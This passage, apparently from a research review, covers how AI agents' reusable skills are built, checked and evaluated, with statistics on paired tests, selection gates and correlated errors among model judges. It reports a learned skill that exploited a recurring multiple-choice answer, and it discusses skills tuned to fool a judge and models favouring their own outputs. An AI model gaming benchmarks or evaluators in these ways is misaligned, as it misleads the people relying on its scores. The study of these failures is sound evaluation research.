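Skill-V did best on WebShop and came second to Skill1 on ALFWorld. It needed about 200 library entries there, while Skill1 filled its limit of 5,000. However, the two systems may count entries differently.

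Without the replay check, the system accepted 46 revisions, only 27 of which would have met all the check's conditions, and it completed 75.0% of ALFWorld tasks. With the check, it accepted 10 revisions and completed 95.3%. Bad revisions may not explain the whole 20-point gap, because the model trains alongside its library, so a different library also produces a different model. When Ma and colleagues kept the final model fixed and changed only its library, it completed 78.6% of tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the starting library and 95.3% with the final one. The 6.3-point gain from the starting library to the final one better isolates the effect of changing the library, though those changes include new skills as well as revised contracts.

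Preconditions seem to matter a great deal. An agent that chose skills only by how closely their text resembled the task succeeded 71.9% of the time. Its success rate rose to 89.1% when a program also checked the contracts' conditions, and to 95.3% when a model also judged whether each skill applied.

But the replay check doesn't cover new skills. A new skill enters the library as text, without a rubric, and agents can use it immediately. An agent can therefore follow a wrong procedure before the system has an executable test for it.

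### Skills from verified successes

Another approach is to restrict the evidence that a skill can be based on. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service from their company, Zep. When an agent finishes a task, Zep records the reported result and, separately, who or what verified it. Only a success confirmed by an independent verifier, such as a test suite or an authorised person, can support a new skill. Failed attempts can contribute only warnings about what goes wrong.

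At Zep, one model drafts a skill and cites recorded events for each claim. A second model checks the claims against those events, and a program confirms that the events exist. Zep doesn't run the skill, because that would require a sandbox and access to every customer's tools. Customers can require their own tests before a skill becomes active.

Zep has therefore verified the attempt behind a skill but not the skill itself. The day-first skill, for example, came from a real success but was too broad. As a partial safeguard, Zep limits any skill based on a single task to the tools and environments used in that task.

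Chalef and colleagues tested the service in November 2026 by having a strong "teacher" model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt tasks from three benchmarks. Zep wrote skills from the teacher's verified successes, and three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised scores by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. The developer tested its own product, but it scored the results with the benchmarks' automatic checkers and reported the corrections it made to those checkers.

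The gains came mostly from tasks that the teacher had solved. On a bank customer service benchmark, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points on tasks that the teacher passed in all four tries and 0.6 points on tasks it never passed. On office tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, they gained 11.0 to 18.2 points where the teacher had passed and 2.0 to 5.6 where it had failed. The skills evidently help a cheaper model repeat a known solution. Part of the gain on the bank benchmark may arise because the skills name tools that an agent would otherwise have to find in the bank's documents.

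In a smaller experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B learned skills from its own runs in ALFWorld and then worked in rooms it had not seen. The skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt included the same worked example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of task. They therefore transferred to new rooms, but helped much less when the prompt already showed the procedure.

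None of these experiments includes skills written from unverified attempts, so they don't show how much the verification added. One of the failures also shows that verifying attempts can't prevent every mistake, because a skill that combines correct attempts can still be wrong. Two versions of an AppWorld task had different rules, one asking for items that the user had "liked and downloaded" and the other for items "liked or downloaded". Zep combined them into a skill with only one of the rules.

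### When the check is a proof

In formal mathematics, a check can cover every case. LEGO-Prover, an early system from 2023, had a language model build a library of lemmas, which are proved statements that later proofs can use. Each lemma serves as a skill, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks every step of each lemma's proof against fixed rules of logic. Many newer AI systems write proofs for Lean, another proof assistant, which has its own large lemma library called Mathlib.

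A proof assistant also enforces a lemma's conditions every time a proof uses it. If a lemma holds only for positive numbers, nobody can apply it to a number without first proving that the number is positive. An agent can load the day-first skill without first showing that the skill's conditions hold.

However, a proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down. Suppose an agent writes a function f that converts cubic millimetres to cubic centimetres and a function g that converts them back. It then proves that, for every volume x,

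g(f(x)) = x

A conversion can satisfy this statement and still be wrong. If the agent mistakenly uses 10 instead of 1,000 in both functions, then f(x) = x/10 and g(x) = 10x. The statement is still true and the proof is valid, but the volumes f returns are 100 times too large.

A better specification says that a cube with sides of a millimetres has the same volume as a cube with sides of a/10 centimetres:

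f(a³) = (a/10)³ = a³/1,000

This rules out the wrong factor for cubes of every size, which no finite set of tests could do. But its author still has to know that a centimetre is ten millimetres, and no theorem about f can establish whether the numbers in a particular scan file are in millimetres.

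## How can one tell whether a skill helps?

A skill can pass its execution tests and still lower an agent's results. The agent may follow the skill where its own approach would have worked better, or spend so many steps on the skill's checks that it runs out of time. To find out whether a skill helps, a tester has to run a paired evaluation, which compares results task by task on the same tasks with and without the skill, keeping the model, harness, tools and time limit the same.

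### Tasks repaired and tasks broken

A skill repairs a task if the agent fails it without the skill and passes it with the skill. It breaks a task if the reverse happens. The difference is the skill's net effect:

net effect = tasks repaired − tasks broken

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks without a skill. With the skill, it passes 12 of the 40 tasks it had failed, but fails 5 of the 60 it had passed. The net gain is 12 − 5 = 7 tasks, which raises the pass rate from 60% to 67%.

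The pass rate shows only the net gain of seven tasks, so someone should read the trajectories of the five broken tasks before admitting the skill. If all five are American forms on which the agent entered the day first, the author can narrow the date rule and keep the 12 repairs. If they are the five tasks where mistakes do the most harm, the skill may do more harm than good despite the higher pass rate.

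Skills often break tasks that agents complete without them. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran three agents on 486 office tasks without skills, then with each of three skill libraries written by models. Across all comparisons, the libraries repaired tasks 553 times and broke them 324 times. When Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 answered questions about US Treasury documents, the three libraries repaired 10, 11 and 12 tasks and broke 2, 4 and 7 respectively, so the one that repaired the fewest had the best net effect.

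Some of these results would have changed anyway, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition. An agent that passes a task half the time will pass without the skill and fail with it in a quarter of comparisons, even if the skill does nothing. Tank and Nama also traced 32 of the 243 broken spreadsheet tasks to the grader, which could not calculate some Excel functions and marked correct formulas wrong.

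### How a sound procedure breaks a task

One Treasury question asked how much public-works spending differed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly answered 142 million dollars. With one of the skill libraries, it loaded two skills, on finding figures and doing arithmetic, but read 949 instead of 549 for 1934 and answered 542 million. An execution test of the arithmetic would have passed both times because the subtraction was correct.

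Tank and Nama attribute 59 of the 81 broken Treasury tasks to this kind of error, in which a skill's procedure leads the agent to the wrong table, year or definition. One person assigned these labels from the trajectories, so the exact count is uncertain.

A skill may change an answer even when the agent never opens it. On a question about customs duties, an agent with no skills gave the correct answer, 37.7%. With each of the three skill libraries installed, it answered 38.8%, although it opened no skill in any of those runs. The harness keeps skill descriptions in the prompt throughout, and Tank and Nama suspect that the words "revised" and "customs" in two of them caused the change. They recommend testing agents with no skills, with descriptions only, and with complete skills.

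### How many runs a comparison needs

In the example with 12 repaired and 5 broken tasks, 17 tasks changed. If the skill had no effect, each would be as likely to be repaired as broken, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives a 14% probability that 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5. A net effect of +7 on 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence that the skill helps. With the same proportions on 200 tasks (24 repaired and 10 broken), the probability falls to 2.4%.

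Tank and Nama made 18 comparisons of this kind, one for each combination of agent, library and benchmark. Five were significant at the 5% level. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three remained significant, all from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

A tester can also work out the number of runs in advance. If the runs with and without the skill are independent, each condition needs about

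n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs, where p is the pass rate and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a useless skill would appear to make a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real change of size d four times in five. For a 5-point change near a 50% pass rate,

n = 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025 = 1,570.

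That is 3,140 runs in total, and detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. Running each task once with the skill and once without reduces the number, because tasks with the same result both times add no noise. If the result differs on 17% of tasks, as in the example, about 530 tasks (1,060 runs) are enough. They have to be different tasks, since running ten tasks many times would measure the skill's effect on those ten only.

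Many published gains rest on fewer runs than this. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two layouts of the same skills: one long file, or a short SKILL.md that points to supporting files. With the split layout, agents used an average of 3.85 skill files per run instead of 1.18, so the layout clearly changed their behavior. They also passed 17 more runs out of 410, but a gain of 4 percentage points on that many runs could easily be chance.

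### Three ways to choose among candidates

Several systems use such comparisons to build skills automatically. A model writes candidate skills from the agent's past runs, and the system tests the candidates on tasks the model did not learn from.

*SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) selects skills by net effect. A model compares failed attempts with successful attempts at similar tasks, identifies what the failed ones left out, and writes a skill from these findings. The system tries the skill on a set of verification tasks and revises it for up to eight rounds, using the tasks that the skill repaired, broke or left failing. It then picks the version with the highest net effect. The agent gets this version only if its net effect is at least two tasks and at least 5% of the verification tasks, and otherwise works without a skill.

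Ma and colleagues tested the results on held-out tasks in 80 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 50, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 25, including those where the system rejected the skill. The average gain for each of the eight models was between 3.3 and 10.1 points. One rejected coding skill would have lowered a model's accuracy from 25.3% to 16.0%. But the system also accepted a skill that repaired 51 of 255 household tasks and broke 57, and a chemistry skill that repaired 3 of 30 tasks and broke 10. The chemistry benchmark left only about nine tasks for verification, so a skill could pass with a net gain of two tasks.

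*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a single skill document through small edits. An optimiser model processes a batch of scored attempts and proposes additions, deletions and replacements, by default no more than four at a time. The system keeps the edited skill only if it scores strictly higher than the current version on a held-out selection set. The optimiser also receives recent rejected edits, which helps it avoid proposing them again. The reported results come from a separate test set.

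Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, and in each one it matched or beat every alternative they tried. With GPT-5.5 and no agent harness, it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%, a gain of 23.5 points. The gain was 24.8 points in Codex and 19.1 in Claude Code. Each finished GPT-5.5 skill contained one to four accepted edits and took 21 million to 214 million tokens to train. Human-written skills averaged about 74% on the same six benchmarks, which is well over half of the 23.5-point gain.

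Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, keep a set of top performers instead of a single best version. The set holds a fixed number of versions of the agent, each with its own skills, and the system works on them in turn. One model diagnoses a version's failures, and another writes or edits a skill to address them. The new version replaces the weakest member of the set if it scores higher on validation tasks. Until the set is full, a new version gets in whatever its score. This lets the system build on a version that is not yet the best. (Alzubi and colleagues call the set a Pareto frontier, a term for options that trade off several goals, but they rank the versions by one score.)

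EvoSkill raised the accuracy of Claude Code running Opus 4.5 from 60.6% to 67.9% on Treasury questions and from 26.6% to 38.7% on questions that require searching the web. A skill developed on the web questions also raised accuracy on a different browsing benchmark from 43.5% to 48.8%. However, the evidence used to select skills is thin. Alzubi and colleagues used 17 validation questions for the Treasury benchmark, so each was worth 5.9 points, and they ran each configuration once. The 67.9% also comes from merging skills from several runs, and the best single run reached 65.8%.

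### When the winner was lucky

Testing many candidates makes it likely that some useless ones will pass by chance. Suppose a model proposes 200 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing the test. About 10 of them (200 × 0.05) will get into the library. Even with 20 useless edits, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Gates in use can let through far more than 5% of useless edits. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, simulated submitting the old skill, unchanged, as the new candidate. A gate that accepts any candidate with a higher score on one run of at most 30 tasks let the unchanged skill through 24% to 41% of the time. At that rate, 48 to 82 of the 200 useless edits would get in. Requiring the candidate to win again on a second run cut the rate to between 6% and 17%. The stricter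 gate also rejected some good edits, keeping between 55% and 94% of those that truly solved two more tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also ran SkillOpt and two similar systems, GEPA and SkillAdam, on long tasks such as repairing a computer system from the command line. All three started from a human-written skill that tells the agent to check its work before declaring it finished. On new tasks, agents using the 16 skills these systems produced scored 0.1 points higher on average than agents using the original, and read 16% more input tokens. With one of the two models tested, about half of the added rules told the agent to check its work again. Each extra turn adds many input tokens because the harness sends the model the whole conversation again.

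This result looks very different from SkillOpt's 23.5 points, but Yang and colleagues measured gains over no skill, while Zhou and colleagues measured them over a good human-written one. When Zhou and colleagues started SkillOpt from a three-word skill on a benchmark of business workflows, it gained 18.3 points, which only matched the run that started from the human-written skill. Zhou and colleagues also used small selection sets of 9 or 30 tasks, while Yang and colleagues had 140 for one of their benchmarks.

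When a system picks the version of a skill with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, because luck helped that version come first. In SkillGen's eighth round, the latest candidate averaged 3.1 points below the agent without a skill, while the best version so far averaged 8.1 points above it. Ma and colleagues measured both on the same verification tasks that the system had used to pick the best version, so part of the 11-point gap is due to luck.

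A final test needs fresh tasks that nobody has used to write, revise or choose the skill. The tasks are no longer fresh once someone acts on the results. For example, developers who try several settings and report the one with the best test score have used the test set to choose a setting.

SkillOpt's headline results may be slightly inflated by choosing settings that scored well. With the default settings, Yang and colleagues report scores of 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3% for GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. Their main results on the same benchmarks are 87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9%, which match those of higher-scoring settings. Using the default scores would lower the average gain from 23.5 to about 22 points.

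### What the SkillsBench gains consist of

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, November 2026) reanalysed 8,769 public runs from SkillsBench, the benchmark on which curated skills had raised pass rates by 16.6 points. The runs cover 83 tasks and 28 combinations of model and harness, mostly with three runs using the skill and three without it. For each task, Zhang and Long shuffled the "with skill" and "without skill" labels 100,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. Skills produced a significant gain on 30 tasks and a significant loss on none, at a threshold set so that no more than about 10% of such findings should be false.

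The gains are convincing, but the absence of significant losses is only weak evidence that skills do no harm. With 18 combinations and three runs each, a task has 54 runs per condition, and the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 10 points. A loss on a single task would reliably show up only if it exceeded roughly 24 to 30 points. The losses in the original SkillsBench results were 7.4 points at most, so any of them could be real or due to chance. With ten runs per combination instead of three, the low end of that range would fall from 24 to about 13 points.

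Some of the largest gains also came from an unusual source. Zhang and Long found three tasks for which the skill supplied a grading requirement that the instructions left out:

- The flood-risk task does not define a flood day. The skill does, and the grader expects the counts that follow from a particular definition.
- In a task on earthquakes, the answer has to be a distance correct to 0.01 km. Zhang and Long submitted distances from three methods, and the grader accepted only the one that used the map projection named in the skill.
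- A task on protein data asks for Excel formulas, but the grader reads only their stored results, which a Python library may leave out, as in the hospital-bed task.

These tasks make up 4% of the comparisons and 17% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. The skills for these tasks also contain useful advice, so undeclared requirements probably account for only part of the 17%. Zhang and Long confirmed the problem in the earthquake and protein tasks by running the grader, but in the flood task only by reading the code.

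### Gates that worked only in replay

If a skill mostly hurts agents that can already do a task, a harness could load it only when the agent needs help. Zhang and Long tested a gate that skips the skill if the agent scored at least 80% without it. They first replayed the recorded runs, using the with-skill score when the gate loaded the skill and the no-skill score otherwise. The gate scored 2.65 points higher than always loading the skill.

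After the labels were shuffled, which removes any effect of the skills, the gate still appeared to gain 3.5 points. When the decision was made from some runs and scored on others, the gain was 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.85 to +0.90.

The replay went wrong because it used the same runs to make the decision and to score it. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing a task with or without the skill. It will pass all three no-skill runs 0.7³ = 34% of the time. When it does, the gate skips the skill and the replay records a 100% pass rate, 30 points above the agent's true rate. On average, the gate therefore appears to add about 10 points through luck alone. On new runs, the agent would still pass 70% of the time.

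More elaborate gates did no better. Two used machine learning on 17 features to predict harm, and they gained 1.7 and 2.8 points in replay but showed no measurable gain on held-out runs. A rule that picked whichever condition had done better in the earlier runs lost 1.65 points.

The skills may still do some harm. In 60% of the combinations of task, model and harness, the agent never passed without the skill, so the skill could not lower its score. Zhang and Long also looked at combinations in which the skill seemed to do harm in some of the runs. On the held-out runs, the average loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9 (95% interval −12.9 to −0.7). Some of the harm therefore appears to be real, but there are too few runs to tell where it occurs. A gate that used separate trial tasks to make its decisions might still work.

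### Against a few human-written lines

Even if a long skill works better than no skill, it is a waste if a few lines would work just as well. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, using nine benchmarks, four models and four harnesses in about 720,000 runs. They compared no skill, a skill written in one pass, SkillOpt, and Trace2Skill, a method that starts from a short human-written skill and tries to improve it using the agent's trajectories. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, built all the skills in the main experiment.

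Trace2Skill's improved version did not beat the human-written original on five of the seven benchmarks where Jin and colleagues compared them. The original also beat SkillOpt by 10 to 15 points on three question-answering benchmarks. The table covers the six benchmarks with token records. It shows token use for each kind of skill and how often that kind of skill changed the score by at least five points compared with using no skill.

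| Skill | Median change in tokens | Score rose | Score fell | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one pass | +106% | 15 | 12 | 96 |
| SkillOpt | +94% | 14 | 21 | 96 |
| Human-written, 17 to 85 words | +4% | 28 | 4 | 80 |

The only improved Trace2Skill version in use on these benchmarks was a 2,603-word mathematics skill, which raised token use by 195%. It had also learned a shortcut, because one answer option recurs in many of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions and is correct whenever it appears. With the skill, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with that option and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. A paired evaluation on all 124 questions would show a gain of about 21 points, and fresh questions with the same flaw would seem to confirm it. SkillOpt's 29-point gain with GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark came from a single edit, so it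 is worth checking for the same shortcut.

A skill's effect also depends on the model and harness. A SkillOpt skill built with Qwen3.5-9B cut the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, from 62.0% to 13.6% on questions with supplied documents. 74.1% of the stronger model's responses still contained the correct answer, but the skill had led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of facts. An 18-word skill with instructions to give the shortest possible answer raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 66.2 points in a minimal harness, but by 2.2 points in a harness that already enforced the answer format and reported errors.

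The design puts optimised skills at some disadvantage, because a small model wrote them and three other models used them. Jin and colleagues got mixed results when they had GPT-5.6-sol build the skills for two benchmarks. On a benchmark of business procedures, Trace2Skill now beat the human-written lines by 5.4 points, but SkillOpt did 6.1 points worse than when the small model had built its skill.

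The strongest case for an optimised skill also comes from that benchmark. Without one, Qwen3.5-9B made a payment without checking a required condition. This produced no error message, so the harness had nothing to report. The SkillOpt skill built by Qwen3.5-9B added the missing check. In the harness that reports errors, the model scored 52.6% with no skill, 61.9% with the human-written lines and 65.9% with the SkillOpt skill.

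## Can a model check skills written by a model?

A good paired evaluation needs hundreds of tasks with known answers, and a newly written skill rarely comes with any. Review by another model is an appealing alternative because it takes only a minute or two. Li compares 35 systems by the kind of check they allow. In some, a model grades the skill against a rubric, while seven allow only an indirect check and two allow none. A model's approval is weaker evidence if that model tends to make the same mistakes as the skill's author.

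### Five possible checkers

| Checker | What it sees | Errors it may share with the author |
|---|---|---|
| The author, in the same conversation | the skill, the trajectory and its own reasoning | everything: its reading of the task, its reasoning and its gaps in knowledge |
| A fresh copy of the same model | only what the harness passes on, such as the skill and the task | gaps in knowledge and habits from training |
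| A different model | the same as a fresh copy | mistakes that are common to many models |
| A model that writes and runs tests | the task, the inputs and what the skill actually produced | wrong expected answers, if it has the same mistaken belief |
| A person | whatever they have time to open, and facts from outside the computer | mistakes that the skill explains convincingly |

In 3d-scan-calc, the model that wrote the skill assumed that the scan was in millimetres. If it reread the skill, it would probably find the assumption reasonable. A fresh copy of the model wouldn't see how the first arrived at the unit, but might well make the same guess. A different model might guess differently, which would at least show that the unit was uncertain. A model that writes tests could make a cube of known size, but it would still have to choose a unit for the real scan, whereas a person could ask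 whoever made the scan.

### The arithmetic of a second check

As with a second admission gate, the benefit of a second check depends on whether it misses the same skills as the first. If each check misses 20% of faulty skills, the two together miss 4% when their misses are independent and 20% when their misses are identical. Most pairs of checks will fall somewhere in between:

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

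where m is the share that each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With r = 0.4, both checks miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4%. The second check then catches about half of the faulty skills that got past the first, instead of four-fifths.

Extra checks also reject more sound skills. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them, two independent checks reject almost 10%.

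### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies.

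Some of this agreement may come from questions with a faulty answer key, where two good models give the right answer and both get marked wrong. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a newer model is not necessarily a more independent checker.

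Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences, for example by whether one follows from the other. The label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges,

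effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators' errors coincided less, giving between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions.

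The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the individual models ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best model requires the right answers, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when they aren't available.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on a practical subject. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting can't identify which one. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models make errors that correlate even with those of decision models, a different kind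 of judge.

None of these experiments had models review skills. The correlation could be lower for skills, because a checker that can run a skill's code has evidence that a quiz question doesn't provide. It could also be higher if the skill's text misleads every reader in the same way.

### Do models favour their own work?

Besides sharing the author's errors, a model might be more lenient towards its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and checked their verdicts against the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1, meaning little or no preference,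 for several other models.

A strong model's failures may be harder to spot than a weak model's, which would raise the ratio even without favouritism. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that most apparent self-preference in earlier studies comes from the judge's uncertainty. When a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one, it has already failed to answer the question, so it may just be guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and measured the preference again. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, also found no strong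 sign that leading models favour their own family.

For skills, both explanations lead to much the same problem. A judge that doesn't know the American date order will probably approve the day-first skill, whoever wrote it. Using a different model removes any favouritism towards the author, but it helps only if that model knows the rule, and choosing one from another company doesn't guarantee that. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for how accurate those models were.

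### What the checker sees in CoEvoSkills

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fresh session of the model that wrote the skill as a "surrogate verifier", but controls what it sees. The verifier receives the task's instructions, its input files and background documents, the output that the skill produced, and the verifier's own earlier tests. It doesn't receive the skill itself or the author's reasoning, so a convincing explanation can't influence it. It also can't see the benchmark's own tests.

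The system works in a loop:

1. The author writes a skill and uses it on the task.
2. The surrogate verifier writes tests and runs them on the output.
3. If a test fails, the verifier explains the likely cause and the author revises the skill. The tests stay the same during these repairs, of which there can be up to 15.
4. When every test passes, the system uses the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests. These return only "pass" or "fail".
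5. If the hidden tests fail, the verifier writes harder tests and the loop continues, for up to five rounds of hidden tests.

The table shows results on 85 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the agent had | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6 |
| Background documents only | 42.4 |
| Skill revised without the surrogate verifier | 41.1 |
| Human-curated skill | 53.5 |
| Skill revised with the surrogate verifier | 71.1 |

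Without the surrogate verifier, the author was still told up to five times whether its skill had passed the hidden tests. This didn't help, since the agent did about as well with only the background documents. The 30-point difference between 41.1% and 71.1% therefore seems to come from detailed feedback about what was wrong. The 41.1% and 42.4% figures come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points.

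The experiment doesn't show what the surrogate verifier can do alone, because every version that revised skills also used the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues scored the finished skills on the same tasks and tests that had guided the revisions, so the 71.1% is weak evidence of how the skills would do on new tasks.

A task to find a planet's orbital period in days, correct to five decimal places, shows why the hidden tests were needed. The surrogate verifier accepted any answer within 1% of its own estimate, so the skill passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but only three of the four hidden ones. Later, the verifier calculated 3.24158 days and rejected the agent's more accurate answer of 3.24156 because it couldn't tell its own error from the agent's.

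### Tests built from outside documents

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that builds skills without using hidden tests. A model first searches the web for documentation, code and papers about the task and plans one to four skills. The system then searches for facts that a test could use, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a worked example with a known answer. Next, the agent drafts the skills and tries them on the task.

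A separate session of the model turns the facts from the second search into tests of the output. Like CoEvoSkills' verifier, it isn't given the author's reasoning or code. If a test fails, another model decides whether the skill has a bug or lacks knowledge. If it lacks knowledge, the system searches the web again. The system allows three rounds of repairs.

On SkillsBench, the skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%. With human-written skills, the pass rates were 44.5% and 44.8%. As in CoEvoSkills, each skill was built for the task it was scored on, though here the real tests were not used to build it.

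The gain is much more impressive than the tests' ability to tell good results from bad ones. The next table compares their outcomes with those of the hidden tests on 84 tasks.

| | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed OpenSkill's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed OpenSkill's tests | 8 | 18 |

If OpenSkill's tests were used to decide which results to accept, they would accept 80% of the good ones (33 of 41) and 58% of the bad ones (25 of 43). This would raise the share of good results only from 49% to 57%. But 12 of the 25 bad results accepted passed most of the hidden tests, and only two were completely wrong. The tests may be more useful for finding things to repair than for deciding when a skill is finished.

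A wrong source could also corrupt both the skill and its test. Suppose a popular tutorial wrongly states that all 3D scans are in millimetres. The author finds the tutorial and puts the rule in the skill. The checker finds a worked example copied from the same tutorial and puts it in the test. The skill then passes, even though the author and checker worked in separate sessions. If only the test came from the tutorial, a correct skill would fail, and the author might "repair" it by adding the mistake.

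OpenSkill tells the second search not to repeat what the first found, which should make the two sources more varied. But different pages can contain the same copied error. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that web sources may be outdated or contradictory, and call for tracking where each fact came from and checking the source.

### Checking agreement against evidence

Several attempts at a task can agree and all be wrong. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind CoEvoSkills) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt office tasks ten times each and compared the claims in its answers. Where all ten attempts agreed, the shared claim was wrong 34% of the time. Where they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

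VeriHarness therefore gives the same model two separate jobs. One session takes the claims on which the attempts differ and searches the source files for evidence that could settle those claims. Another looks for evidence that the shared claims are wrong. For instance, three attempts might all give a company's revenue in dollars when the accounts are in euros. A third session reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

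Compared with a single attempt, this raised the average score across five benchmarks by 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash. So a checker that uses the same model can be useful if it has to look things up. But when the model could only choose among the attempts, giving it the same files and tools without VeriHarness's procedure produced only about half of the gain.

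Shared errors remained the hardest to find. In about 70% of those that the second session examined but missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. Ten attempts that all load the same faulty skill would probably produce many shared errors.

### Checking skills that a model wrote for itself

VeriHarness's sessions use skills of their own, which describe what to check. One, for example, tells the model to read the years in a growth rate's label and confirm that the formula covers them. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote such skills from its failures on development tasks. Zhang and colleagues then tested four libraries on held-out tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting work, and SpreadsheetBench 2:

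- Skills that the model developed from an empty library scored 11.0 and 5.7 points higher than the empty library.
- They also beat a fixed library written by people on both benchmarks.
- Skills that the model developed from the human-written library did best, scoring 6.8 and 3.7 points higher than that library.

This is good evidence against the idea that machine-written skills are always worse than human ones. People still contributed a lot, since the best results started from their library. The model also had help that most agents lack. It had the benchmark's item-by-item grades on the roughly three-quarters of tasks used for development, and a new library replaced the old one only if it scored at least as well on those tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't establish that the differences are statistically significant, and some updates lowered the score on held-out tasks.

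In separate runs on the two benchmarks, the model also wrote a skill to address its own weakness, with a warning that a recalculation matching the other attempts doesn't confirm the answer.

### When the author optimises for the judge

A judge's score depends on both the quality of the skill and the judge's own errors and preferences. A model that keeps revising a skill until the judge approves may improve it, or may only find a version that the judge wrongly accepts.

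Repeated tries can get a faulty skill past a judge by luck, just as they can get a useless edit past a selection test. If each of five faulty versions has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass. In practice, the results won't be independent. A judge that always recognises the fault will reject every version, and feedback on what to change may help a faulty skill pass sooner.

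When OpenSkill was allowed more rounds to revise skills against its own tests, the skills did worse on the real tasks. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skill, 82.7% with skills revised for up to three rounds, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. The differences are small, but Yan and colleagues conclude that the extra rounds fitted the skills to OpenSkill's tests.

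The risk is greater when a model judges skills it wrote itself. Pombal and colleagues warn that a self-improving model can end up optimised for its own preferences instead of getting better at the task.

### What the remedies cost

Hidden tests keep the author from fitting a skill to the details of the check. Someone has to write the tests and work out the right answers, which can take longer than writing the skill. The tests also become less effective with repeated use, because each pass or fail reveals a little about what they contain. CoEvoSkills limits this leakage to five rounds per task.

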